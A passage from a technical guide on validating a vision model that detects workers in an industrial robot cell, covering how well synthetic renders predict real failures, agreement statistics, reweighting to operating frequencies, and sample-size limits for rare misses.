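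Testers should recreate a synthetic failure in several real scenes, because the model may detect the worker in a single scene by chance. If half of all such scenes cause a miss, the model would detect the worker in all five of five independent attempts only about 3 percent of the time. If the failure does not recur in several attempts, the tester should compare the real and synthetic images for differences in contrast, outline or noise before dismissing it.

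Recorded footage can supply examples that nobody has to act out. It is worth checking whenever one of the cell's light barriers or its motion detector responded but the vision model reported neither a person nor an AGV, because the model may have missed someone. The matching step from *GH-ESD* can also search the footage for a described situation. It takes about ten seconds per 1,000 images on one data-centre graphics card, so searching one frame per second from three cameras over an eight-hour shift (86,400 images) would take about 14 minutes per description. The searching model may miss the same unusual workers as the vision model, so an empty result does not show that the situation never occurred.

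### Repairing the model and testing it again

Once a failure mode is confirmed, the developer usually adds images of it to the training data. Those images can't then show that the fix worked, because a model can learn to detect the workers and backgrounds in them and still miss other workers who bend down. With synthetic images, it may also learn to recognise a trace left by the generator, such as an unusually smooth edge around the worker.

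Baresi and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on a mixture of original and generated images and report a 52.27 percent increase in accuracy on the generated test cases. They describe no separate set of generated images for the retest, so the increase may reflect familiarity with the pictures rather than a general improvement. They also report a 20.19 percent improvement on the original test set. This improvement can't be in percentage points, because the model was wrong on only 5.26 percent of those images before retraining.

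Zhang and colleagues used a better approach, choosing training data with a description of the failure and keeping the failing images out of training. After finding that a detector often missed bicycles partially hidden by a person, they searched a separate training collection for images that fitted this description and gave them more weight during retraining. Mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all bicycle images.

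In the cell, the tester should divide the material for each failure mode before the developer sees any of it. Suppose there are 60 failing images of workers bending down, made from 12 original recordings. The developer receives all the images from six recordings, and the tester keeps those from the other six for the retest. As with training and test images, the two halves should share no workers and no altered copies of the same recording. The retest set should also contain staged recordings and, if possible, images from a different renderer or generator, so that a model that has only learned to recognize artifacts left by the first tool will fail.

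The number of retest cases needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the repaired model detects the worker in all 59 of 59 independent cases, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such cases. The six locked recordings are far too few, so most of the retest cases have to be new.

A retest set becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developer studies the images the model failed on and uses them to fix it, the tester needs new images for the next test. The set also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, if the developer never sees the images but submits ten versions of the model and keeps the one that passes.

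Retraining can also make a model fail on cases it used to handle. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that an update meant to raise overall accuracy may introduce errors under particular conditions. The tester should therefore run the old and new models on the whole stress test set and look first at the people only the new model misses.

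## Measuring how well synthetic results predict real ones

Staging a synthetic failure in the real cell shows only whether that one failure happens there too. A rendered test set may contain thousands of other scenes that nobody will stage. How far testers can trust those results depends on the synthetic-to-real gap, the difference between a model's behaviour on synthetic images and on real images of the same situations. According to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), there is no standard benchmark for judging whether synthetic data are representative, so testers have to measure the gap for their own model and images.

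### Three kinds of agreement

| Agreement | How to measure it | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | Difference in miss rate, with a confidence interval | The synthetic miss rate is close to the real one |
| Same order of easy and hard conditions | Rank correlation | The hardest synthetic conditions are the ones to record first |
| Failure on the same scenes | Paired comparison | A miss in a synthetic scene probably means a miss in its real counterpart |

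Synthetic and real results can agree in one way but not in another. Suppose a tester photographs 100 scenes with a worker, renders the same 100, and the model misses the worker in ten photographs and ten renders. The scores are identical, but if only one scene is in both groups, the overlap is no larger than expected by chance, and a developer who fixes the rendered failures may leave the real ones unfixed. A renderer that doubles the miss rate in every condition produces the wrong scores but still ranks the conditions correctly.

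For the order of *n* conditions, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a condition's rank in the real test and its rank in the synthetic one. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) uses the same measure to check whether a synthetic benchmark ranks models correctly. A tester with one model ranks conditions instead.

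For individual scenes, Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance:

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the share of scenes with the same outcome in both versions and *e* is the share expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this use of kappa to compare the errors of neural networks and people. In the example above, *o* and *e* are both 0.82, so *κ* is 0. If eight of the ten misses coincided, *κ* would be 0.78.

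*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes two weaknesses of kappa: it is undefined when there are no errors, and it cannot be high when the two error rates differ widely. If the model missed 30 of 100 renders and ten of the 100 matching photographs, kappa could not exceed 0.41, even if all ten real misses were among the 30. It is therefore best to report the four counts used to calculate it: pairs missed in both versions, only in the photograph, only in the render, and in neither.

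### Comparing scores on matched scenes

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct comparisons. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8, both trained on real photographs, on five real driving videos from KITTI and a computer-generated clone of each. The table gives the average precision for vehicles.

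| Scene | Small model, real | Small model, clone | Large model, real | Large model, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intersection, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The scores differ by 0.07 on average for the small model and 0.04 for the large one. Both models have a rank correlation of 0.70, because the easiest and hardest scenes match but the three in between are in a different order.

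The tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, because a significance test does not show whether such differences matter. For the large model on the forest road, an ordinary test found no significant difference between 0.86 and 0.88, while a test that compared the frames in pairs found a highly significant one. Pairing removes the variation between frames, so a paired test can detect very small differences.

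Some of the gap came from the labels. In the crowded urban scene, annotators marked 2,898 vehicles in the real video, while software marked 5,327 in the clone, including cars that were barely visible. The large model missed 12 percent of the labelled vehicles in the real video and 32 percent in the clone, even though Fokkinga and colleagues had already removed the smallest boxes to make the labels more alike. For the robot cell, the same person should label both versions of a scene by the same rule.

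How well synthetic results match real ones also depends on the score used. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* compares real obstacles on roads with generated ones in the same places. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 14 percent of the real obstacles and 16 percent of the generated ones, but its average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Average precision also penalises loosely fitting boxes, and a generated object may not fill the space its label marks.

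*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), a study of person detection in the dark, reports a similar result. The detector scored about the same on real dark images and on artificially darkened ones with realistic sensor noise, but the scores diverged when predicted boxes had to match the labeled boxes closely. The darkened images had kept their labels from normal light, which were probably more precise than labels drawn on dark images. For a safety function, it is more useful to compare how many people the detector misses than how closely the boxes match, as long as the boxes are accurate enough to place each person in the right zone.

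### Finding the hard conditions

In a second experiment, Fokkinga and colleagues filmed an intersection in Eindhoven and built a 3D model of it. They labelled 60 real frames for each of four conditions and rendered 1,000 synthetic ones, placing the vehicles at random along the lanes. The table gives the share of vehicles the large model missed.

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 18% | 20% |
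| Daylight, rain | 16% | 20% |
| Night | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 35% | 33% |

The simulated and real results agree well in daylight, but the simulation gives the wrong cause for the extra misses at night. In the simulation, darkness alone accounted for them and rain added none, whereas in the real images darkness alone did little harm and most of the extra misses came when it was also raining. A tester who relied on the simulation would have collected more images of dry nights. The real night figures are uncertain because they come from only about 200 vehicles per condition, but they are a good reason to check combinations of conditions as well as single ones.

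In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used generated images to decide which real images to collect. They generated 5,453 aerial views with Google's Imagen 3, covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather. They then trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet) on each of three real aerial datasets and tested the nine resulting models on the generated images.

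A scene type counted as weak if its AP50 was more than one percentage point below the model's overall figure. AP50 is average precision when a predicted box must overlap the labelled one by at least 50 percent. Urban scenes were weak for all nine models, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two.

The team next collected 2,284 real images of these scene types from Miami, 2,000 from industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 from the desert around Phoenix. Adding the relevant images to the training data raised AP50 in eight of the nine cases. The largest gain was 13.4 points, from 81.6 to 95.0 percent. For the models trained on the DOTAv2 dataset, the team also ran a control with the same number of images chosen without regard to the weak scenes. This lowered the scores of two of the three detectors on most scene types.

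Panev and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses found in generated images closely match those in real ones. Their evidence is indirect because they measured the gains in AP50 on the generated images. They give no scores by scene type on real test images, so readers can't calculate a rank correlation from the published results. The experiment does show that real city images improve a detector's performance on generated cities, so the two must share relevant features.

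The study doesn't show whether the detectors were equally weak on real cities. Urban scenes were one of the two most common types in DOTAv2, yet the models trained on it were also weak on synthetic cities. Crowded streets may be harder, or the generator may draw them less well. The labels may also be incomplete. Two AI models proposed 53,885 boxes and a person approved 31,519 of them, but a vehicle that neither model proposed has no label, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's score.

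Synthetic and real results agree more readily on how models compare than on how conditions compare. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between various models' robustness to artificial image corruption and their robustness to real bad weather. This supports using artificial corruption to choose between models. It does not mean that artificial fog predicts how a particular model will behave in real fog, and the correlation was weaker for some individual types of corruption.

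### Failing on the same scenes

The street-scene study comes closest to comparing individual scenes. Its researchers took 179 real photographs, each with one obstacle on the road, and replaced the obstacle with 20 generated objects in turn. They did this four times with slightly different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene.

Misses per scene in the real photographs correlated with those in the generated sets at 0.44 to 0.61, while the generated sets correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.96. If a tester repeats a synthetic test with new settings and gets nearly the same result, this shows only that the generator is consistent, not that the result holds for real photographs.

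The lower figures probably understate the agreement, because each real scene had only one image, while each generated scene had 20, and a single hit or miss is a noisy measure of how hard a scene is. The real and generated objects also differed, so the correlation must come largely from the background and position they shared. In further tests, an object's position affected detection more than what the object was. In the robot cell, a rendered worker should therefore stand exactly where the real one stood, and the pairs should cover the whole floor.

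### When the model has trained on synthetic images

Most published figures for the synthetic-to-real gap come from detectors trained on synthetic images. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 19,110 renders of hands assembling a vacuum pump. Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained detectors of industrial parts on two sets of renders from their tool SynthRender, one with random surface materials and one with materials chosen by hand.

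| Detector | Measure | Synthetic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump assembly | Precision | 99.46% | 97.38% |
| Pump assembly | Recall | 98.54% | 75.49% |
| Industrial parts, random materials | mAP@50 | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Industrial parts, chosen materials | mAP@50 | 99.3% | 92.5% |

The pump detector's precision hardly changed, but its share of missed objects rose from 1.5 percent on synthetic images to 24.5 percent on real ones. Its developers suspect that the cause is reflections from the metal parts, which are hard to render accurately. Recall on real images was 85 percent in normal light and 66 percent in dim light. The real test was also less strict than the synthetic one, because the real images had no labelled boxes and a detection could count even if it was in the wrong place.

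The two parts detectors tied on their synthetic tests because the tests were too easy to show a difference between them. On real images, one was clearly better, by 4 to 7 points in mAP@50 and by 14 to 16 points when the measure also included stricter requirements for box overlap.

In both studies, the synthetic test images came from the same process as the training images, so the real images were unfamiliar to the models. For a model trained on real images, the synthetic ones are unfamiliar. Oddities in the renders can make it miss things it would detect in the hall, as with the simulated nights in Eindhoven. Renders can also be too easy if they leave out clutter, noise or difficult clothing, so it is not certain in advance whether a synthetic test will understate or overstate the model's real performance.

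A gap from one case therefore cannot correct a score from the other. If a model trained on photographs misses 10 percent of rendered workers, it would be wrong to add 23 points to that figure because the pump detector lost that much recall. The tester should ask whether the developer trained on synthetic images and, if so, which tool made them. If the developer used the tester's own renderer, testing with a different one is safer. The tester also has to measure the gap again after retraining, because it can differ between models even on the same images. On one KITTI scene, the small YOLOv8 model scored significantly differently on the real video and the clone, while an ordinary test found no significant difference for the large model.

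### An agreement study for the robot cell

The following study would compare photographs of the cell with matching renders under six conditions, using 40 pairs for each. Ten workers would each take up four positions per condition, with the arm parked and its power locked off. BMW's testers took seven minutes per scene in a car. At that pace, the 240 scenes would take 28 hours.

For each photograph, the tester records the worker's position and posture, the clothing, the lamp settings and the angles of the arm, then renders the same scene with a simulated version of the same camera. The tester finishes and labels all the renders before running the vision model on any photograph or render, to avoid the temptation to adjust a render until its result matches the photograph's. Any tuning of the renderer should use a separate set of pairs.

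The tester also writes down the rules for rejecting the simulator beforehand. The limits here are illustrative:

- **Score:** reject it if the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall difference in miss rate extends beyond 10 percentage points either way. Reject it for a single condition if the miss rates there differ by more than 15 points.
- **Order:** reject it for ranking conditions if the rank correlation is below 0.82. Six conditions in random order would reach that level only about 3 percent of the time.
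- **Individual scenes:** reject it as a source of specific failures if fewer than half of the rendered misses recur in the paired photographs.

Here is an invented result.

| Condition (40 pairs each) | Missed in photograph | Missed in render | Missed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, work clothes, bright light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright, 200 lux | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Carrying a box | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Half hidden by the parked arm | 10 | 13 | 8 |
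| Crouching | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Fire protection suit | 20 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 54 | 48 | 32 |

The overall miss rates are 22.5 percent for photographs and 20 percent for renders. For *n* pairs, with *b* misses only in the render and *c* only in the photograph, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 16, *c* = 22 and *n* = 240, this is about 2.6 points. The miss rate on the renders is 2.5 points lower, with a confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher. That is within the limit. The interval is slightly too narrow because each worker appears in 24 scenes. Repeating the calculation on random samples of workers, keeping each worker's scenes together, would correct this.

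The simulator also passes the rule for individual scenes, since 32 of the 48 rendered misses recur. But it fails on order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and fails badly on the suit, which the model misses in half of the photographs and fewer than a quarter of the renders. This error is dangerous because the renders make the model look better than it is. The tester should rely on real recordings for suited workers, correct the digital suit, and repeat the comparison with new pairs.

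Forty pairs can reveal a large gap in one condition but can't rule out a moderate one. If the real miss rate is 20 percent, the rate measured on 40 scenes will often be off by six points or more, so conditions of similar difficulty may change rank order by chance. The study also needs some hard conditions, because if the model detects everyone, there are no misses to compare.

Still images also test only the vision model, not the whole system. In the assembly study, dim light cut recall by 20 points, but the share of assembly steps recognised correctly fell by less than two points because the system combined results over ten frames. The tester should therefore add some paired walking sequences and compare missed entries. The agreement results can later help narrow the estimate of the failure rate, but only for the conditions in the study.

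### Rare conditions need their own evidence

If the tester had left the suit out of this study, the simulator would have passed every rule. For the other five conditions, the rank correlation is 0.90, and the overall synthetic and real miss rates differ by only 2.5 points. Those results don't reveal the problem with the suit because none of the other scenes depends on how the renderer draws stiff, reflective fabric. Steam, oil on the lens and low sun also depend on parts of the simulation that ordinary scenes barely use.

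Agreement is also easy to achieve in ordinary scenes. If a model detects 99 percent of upright workers in both photographs and renders, its outcomes must match in at least 98 percent of the photo-render pairs, even if it never misses the worker in both images of a pair. Adding more such pairs raises overall agreement and makes the simulator look better without testing it more rigorously.

In Eindhoven, the gap between real and simulated results in one condition did not reliably predict the gap in another. The large model's average precision differed by 0.06 between real and simulated images in daylight, by 0.20 at night and by 0.02 on rainy nights, which were the hardest condition in the real images. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that some real variation may be too unpredictable to model, in which case the gap cannot close completely.

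Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a way to check a simulation without labelled real images. They compared, for example, how far away the detected vehicles were in the real and simulated images. The distance distributions differed significantly in every scene, even where the average precision was almost the same, so this check could not identify the scenes where the simulation predicted average precision well. They concluded that no one has yet found a way to validate a simulation without real data.

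The tester should stage as many of the cell's rare conditions as is safe, even if that gives only a few pairs of renders and photographs for each. Increasing glare and dust in steps shows the level up to which the renders and photographs agree. Beyond the strongest level anyone has recorded, the tester can only assume that they still agree.

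## Estimating a failure rate

The tester now has a list of situations the model handles badly and a measure of how far to trust synthetic images of them. The tester still needs to estimate how often the system will miss a person on an ordinary day, to compare with the permitted miss rate per entry.

### Why a stress test set gives no operating rate

Suppose the system misses 1 percent of the people who walk in upright and 40 percent of those who crouch. A stress test set with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 20.5 percent. If only 5 percent of the people who enter the real cell crouch, the system misses

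0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

of them. The system is the same in both cases, and the sevenfold difference comes only from the mix of tests. The overall miss rate of a stress test set mostly reflects how many hard cases the testers put in.

The calculation above is called reweighting. If *w*(*c*) is the share of real entries that fall under condition *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the miss rate in tests of that condition, the operating miss rate is

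*q* = Σ *w*(*c*) × *q*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all conditions.

The shares have to come from the plant. If a tester watches recordings of 200 entries and counts ten with a crouching worker, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is 2.4 to 9.0 percent. That uncertainty alone puts the miss rate anywhere from 1.9 to 4.5 percent. A person should do the counting, because a vision model that misses crouching workers will undercount them. The person should count entries instead of frames, because a worker tying a shoe stays in view longer than one walking past.

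Reweighting corrects the balance between conditions but not bias in how tests were chosen within a condition. If a search program kept images of crouching workers because the model failed on them, the 40 percent miss rate is too high, and reweighting won't fix it. Reweighting also can't account for a condition with no tests, because its miss rate hasn't been measured.

Rare conditions can dominate the overall miss rate when the target is strict. At six entries an hour, around the clock, the cell has about 4,400 entries a month. Suppose one of those entries is by a worker in a fire protection suit, whom the system always misses. The overall miss rate is then at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 140 times the target of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

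The tester can also choose how many tests each condition gets. With 100 upright and 100 crouching tests, the standard error of the 2.95 percent is

√(Σ *w*(*c*)² × *q*(*c*) × (1 − *q*(*c*)) / *n*(*c*)),

or about 0.98 percentage points, where *n*(*c*) is the number of tests of condition *c*. Nearly all of this comes from the upright workers, because they make up 95 percent of entries. Moving to 159 upright and 41 crouching tests reduces it to 0.84 points.

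Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, recommend this approach, known as Neyman allocation. The tester first tests a small random sample to get a rough miss rate for each condition, then makes *n*(*c*) proportional to *w*(*c*) × √(*q*(*c*) × (1 − *q*(*c*))). Their printed formula omits the square root. Using it in this example would give more than half of the tests to crouching workers and produce a slightly worse estimate than an even split would.

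### An ODD with frequencies

Reweighting takes one line of arithmetic when there are only two conditions, but a real operational design domain (ODD) has thousands of combinations of conditions, and nobody can count how often each occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to derive these frequencies from simpler information, using obstacle detection for automatic trains as the example.

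The tester first lists the objects and properties in the ODD and divides each property into a few classes, much as in combinatorial testing. The tester then assigns each property a marginal distribution, which is how often each class occurs regardless of the other properties. For the railway, these figures come from weather records and railway institutes.

Next, the tester states which properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical, such as no snow in hot weather. Others are gradual, such as temperature rising towards midday or high-speed lines having gentler curves. Dependencies can greatly change how often a dangerous combination occurs. Suppose 1 percent of the people entering the robot cell wear a fire protection suit and 5 percent crouch. If the two are unrelated, 0.05 percent of entries involve a crouching worker in a suit. If suited workers come mainly to repair equipment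 near the floor and crouch half the time, the share is 0.5 percent, ten times higher, even though the overall rates of suits and crouching are the same.

Software then looks for probabilities *p*(*i*, *j*) for each pair of classes that match both marginals exactly and stay as close as possible to the stated relation *f*. It minimises

Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) × distance(*f*(*i*), *j*),

which mathematicians call a transport problem. Because real relations are rarely this tidy, the tester can add noise. A weight of exp(−*β* × (*f*(*i*) − *j*)²) lets some probability spread to neighbouring classes, and a smaller *β* spreads it further. The software rescales the result until the marginals are right again.

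Repeating this for every dependency gives a model from which the software can draw random test cases, with common situations coming up more often than rare ones. The software picks an exact value within each class, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150, and a renderer can turn the result into a scene.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing each property into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. If the vision model handles a worker crouching sideways much better than one crouching with their back to the camera, "crouching" needs two classes. He concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing the properties as finely as possible.

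The strength of each dependency is often a guess too. This matters most for rare combinations, because ordinary records contain too few of them to check the guess. For the robot cell, the tester could run the estimate with several plausible values and report the range of results.

### When to stop testing

A fixed number of tests, chosen in advance, keeps the tester from stopping at a convenient moment. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable miss rate and *p* the rate the developer expects, for example half of *p*₀. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number of tests:

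*n* ≥ (*z*ᵃ × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)) + *z*ᵇ × √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)².

The constants *z*ᵃ and *z*ᵇ come from the normal distribution. They set the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected and the risk of accepting one whose failure rate only just reaches the limit. If each risk is 5 percent, both constants are 1.645. A limit of 0.001 then requires about 31,500 tests, and the robot cell's target requires about 19 million.

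Published examples tend to be far less strict. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that a claimed failure rate of 5 percent, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, requires 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. They allow a 20 percent risk of each kind of wrong decision, which would be hard to defend for a safety function.

### The objection to combinatorial test sets

Wiesbrock argues that results from combinatorial test sets are not valid without information about how often each situation occurs. Such a set contains roughly equal numbers of each class, however rare the class is in reality. He adds that a single failed test does not show that an AI system is defective, because AI systems always make some errors.

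He and Großmann tested this with an object detector and the COCO collection of everyday photographs. Their test sets resembled the original data less and less as they moved from pairwise to four-way sets. They concluded that such tests would never reproduce the developer's quality figures.

In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of pedestrians and selected test images in five ways. The developer's accuracy was about 0.955. Using equal numbers of each class gave a clearly different figure. Matching the marginal frequencies came much closer, and modelling the dependencies as well came closer still. Marginals estimated from public statistics and experience worked about as well as those counted in the dataset. However, all the test images came from the training set, so the experiment shows how the mix of images affects the measured accuracy, not how accurate the classifier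 would be on new people.

A pass rate of 98 percent on a pairwise set does not predict how often the system will fail over the next 1,000 entries. But testers mainly use pairwise and other combinatorial sets to find failures, and random sampling is poor at that. If a crouching worker in a suit accounts for 0.05 percent of entries, 1,000 randomly drawn tests have a 61 percent chance of including none, whereas any complete pairwise set includes at least one. If the system repeatedly misses that worker, the developer has something to correct, whether or not the overall failure rate is acceptable.

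Testers can also reuse the combinatorial results. Wiesbrock describes how to assign each test to a class and reweight it, provided that every class that occurs in operation has tests. He also suggests fixing one property and sampling the rest at their usual frequencies to check that a system works equally well for every group of people. An average can hide poor performance for one group. In the robot cell, the tester would fix the suit and let posture, light and position vary as they do when suited workers enter the real cell.

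### What a test without failures proves

The common interval for a failure rate is the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p* / *n*). If a system passes every test, this interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails. The rule of three gives a usable interval in that case.

If the true miss rate is *q* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *q* at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

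(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the miss rate were above 3 / *n*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* entries would be less than 5 percent, so a tester who sees none can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 / *n*. Meeting the target of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per entry at that confidence requires about 1.8 million entries without a miss, or 34 years of continuous operation at six entries an hour.

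The test becomes longer if the plan allows some misses.

| Misses allowed | Upper limit for the miss rate | Entries needed for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 3.8 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 6.3 million |

The shortest plan is also the hardest to pass. A system with half the permitted miss rate would miss an average of 1.5 people in 1.8 million entries and would finish without a miss only 22 percent of the time. Wiesbrock's formula requires ten times as many tests because it also limits the risk of rejecting a good system.

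### Why 100,000 renders can count as 200 tests

A large computing cluster could render 1.8 million entries, but that would not solve the problem. The rule of three assumes independent tests, and renders of the same few digital people are not independent.

Suppose the tester renders 100,000 entries with 20 body models, or 5,000 per model. If the vision model has trouble with one figure's outline, it will probably miss that figure in many of its 5,000 entries. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Their correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965, gives an effective sample size of

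*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of tests per group. The correlation *r* is the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between groups, here between body models. It is 0 if the body model makes no difference and 1 if it decides every result.

| Correlation *r* | Effective size of 100,000 renders | Effective size of 1 million renders |
|---|---|---|
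| 0.01 | 1,961 | 1,996 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Making ten times as many renders of the same 20 body models adds almost nothing to the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of body models divided by *r*. The tester needs more body models, and more clothes and movements for the same reason.

Correlated questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. With correlations of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule, the benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions, a fortieth of its nominal size. For a model that answers 75 percent of questions correctly, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

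The tester has to calculate *r* from missed entries rather than confidence scores, because the correlation between missed entries can differ from the correlation between scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

Using *n*ₑ in the rule of three also gives only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own failure rate.

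If no entry failed, the results don't vary and *r* can't be calculated. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of independent groups as the sample size, which is the safest choice here. If the system misses none of 20 body models, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 percent, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This limit assumes that the 20 body models resemble a random sample of the people who enter the cell.

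All the renders also come from the same renderer. If it makes suits too easy to detect, testing with a thousand body models will not reveal the error, and will only give a precise estimate of the miss rate in the simulated cell. Some real tests are needed to estimate the miss rate in the real cell.

### Combining a few real tests with many synthetic ones

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic tests to make an estimate from real tests more precise. The tester runs some situations both in reality and in simulation, as in the agreement study, then runs many more in simulation alone.

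For the robot cell, let *F* be 1 if the system misses the person in the real test and 0 if it does not, and let *G* be the same for the matching synthetic test. The estimate of the real miss rate is

mean of *F* in the pairs + *β* × (mean of *G* in the further synthetic tests − mean of *G* in the pairs).

The part in brackets shows whether the paired situations happened to be easier or harder than average. Suppose the system misses 5 percent of people in 500 real tests, 6 percent in the matching renders and 7 percent in 50,000 further renders. The 500 situations were apparently slightly easier than average, so with a *β* of 0.72, the estimate rises from 5.0 to 5.7 percent. A renderer that makes every situation harder does not bias the estimate, because the extra difficulty affects both means of *G*.

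Luo and colleagues derive the best value of *β* from the pairs. The variance of the estimate is then

(1 / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)) × Var(*F*).

Here *n* is the number of real-synthetic pairs, *k* is the number of further synthetic tests, and *ρ* is the correlation between *F* and *G*. Var(*F*) is the variance of a single real result, which is *q* × (1 − *q*) for a miss rate *q*. Without the synthetic tests, the variance would be Var(*F*) / *n*, so using them multiplies the variance by the middle factor.

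The table shows how many real tests would give the same precision as 500 pairs and 50,000 further synthetic tests.

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent number of real tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 664 |
| 0.8 | 1,365 |
| 0.95 | 4,698 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 50,000 renders are worth only 49 real tests. Rendering more barely helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the 1,365 at a correlation of 0.8 only to 1,389. In the invented agreement study for the cell, the correlation between photographs and renders was 0.53 overall but 0.30 for workers in fire protection suits. Improving the digital suit would therefore be a better use of money than producing more renders.

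*Sim2Val* reports experiments with very high and very low correlations between simulated and real results. In one, a simulator rebuilt recorded drives to help estimate how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 further simulations gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. Another experiment compared how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in simulation and in reality. The correlation was 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a percent.

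The team then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the team could not reuse the training pairs in the estimate. The net reduction in variance was about 6 percent, the same as adding roughly a dozen real tests.

### Rare failures defeat the calculation

The formula assumes that all tests, real and synthetic, are independent and follow the operating frequencies. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test teams tend to collect interesting or dangerous cases instead. The agreement study for the robot cell did so deliberately, with 40 pairs for each condition, so its results would need reweighting before being used in the formula.

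The tester also needs enough real misses to estimate *ρ*. At the cell's target rate, 500 real entries would almost certainly contain none. Every *F* would then be 0, and the correlation would be undefined. With only two or three real misses, the correlation can change greatly depending on whether the model also misses one of them in the renders.

When failures are rare and the renders contain twice as many misses as the real tests, the correlation can't exceed about 0.71, even if every real miss recurs in the renders. A correlation of 0.8, if the tester could establish it, would save at most 64 percent of the real tests, leaving roughly 650,000 of the 1.8 million entries.

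Testers can get around the shortage by measuring something that varies on every entry, such as the distance between the person and the arm when the system requests a stop. Five hundred pairs are plenty for estimating the average distance. But that average can look safe even if the stop comes too late on a few entries, and Luo and colleagues name this focus on averages as a limitation. The method is therefore more useful for estimating the miss rate in a hard condition, where misses are common, than for estimating the overall rate.

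*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) works out how many real results a tester needs when a model can predict the rest. How much the predictions reduce that number again depends on the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome, so a small pilot study can show whether the simulation is worth building.

### Dropping the pairs

Matching each real test to a render is laborious and sometimes impossible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matching with a learned model that predicts the real result for a given situation. The model can train on any related data, including simulations, results from older versions of the system and tests at other sites.

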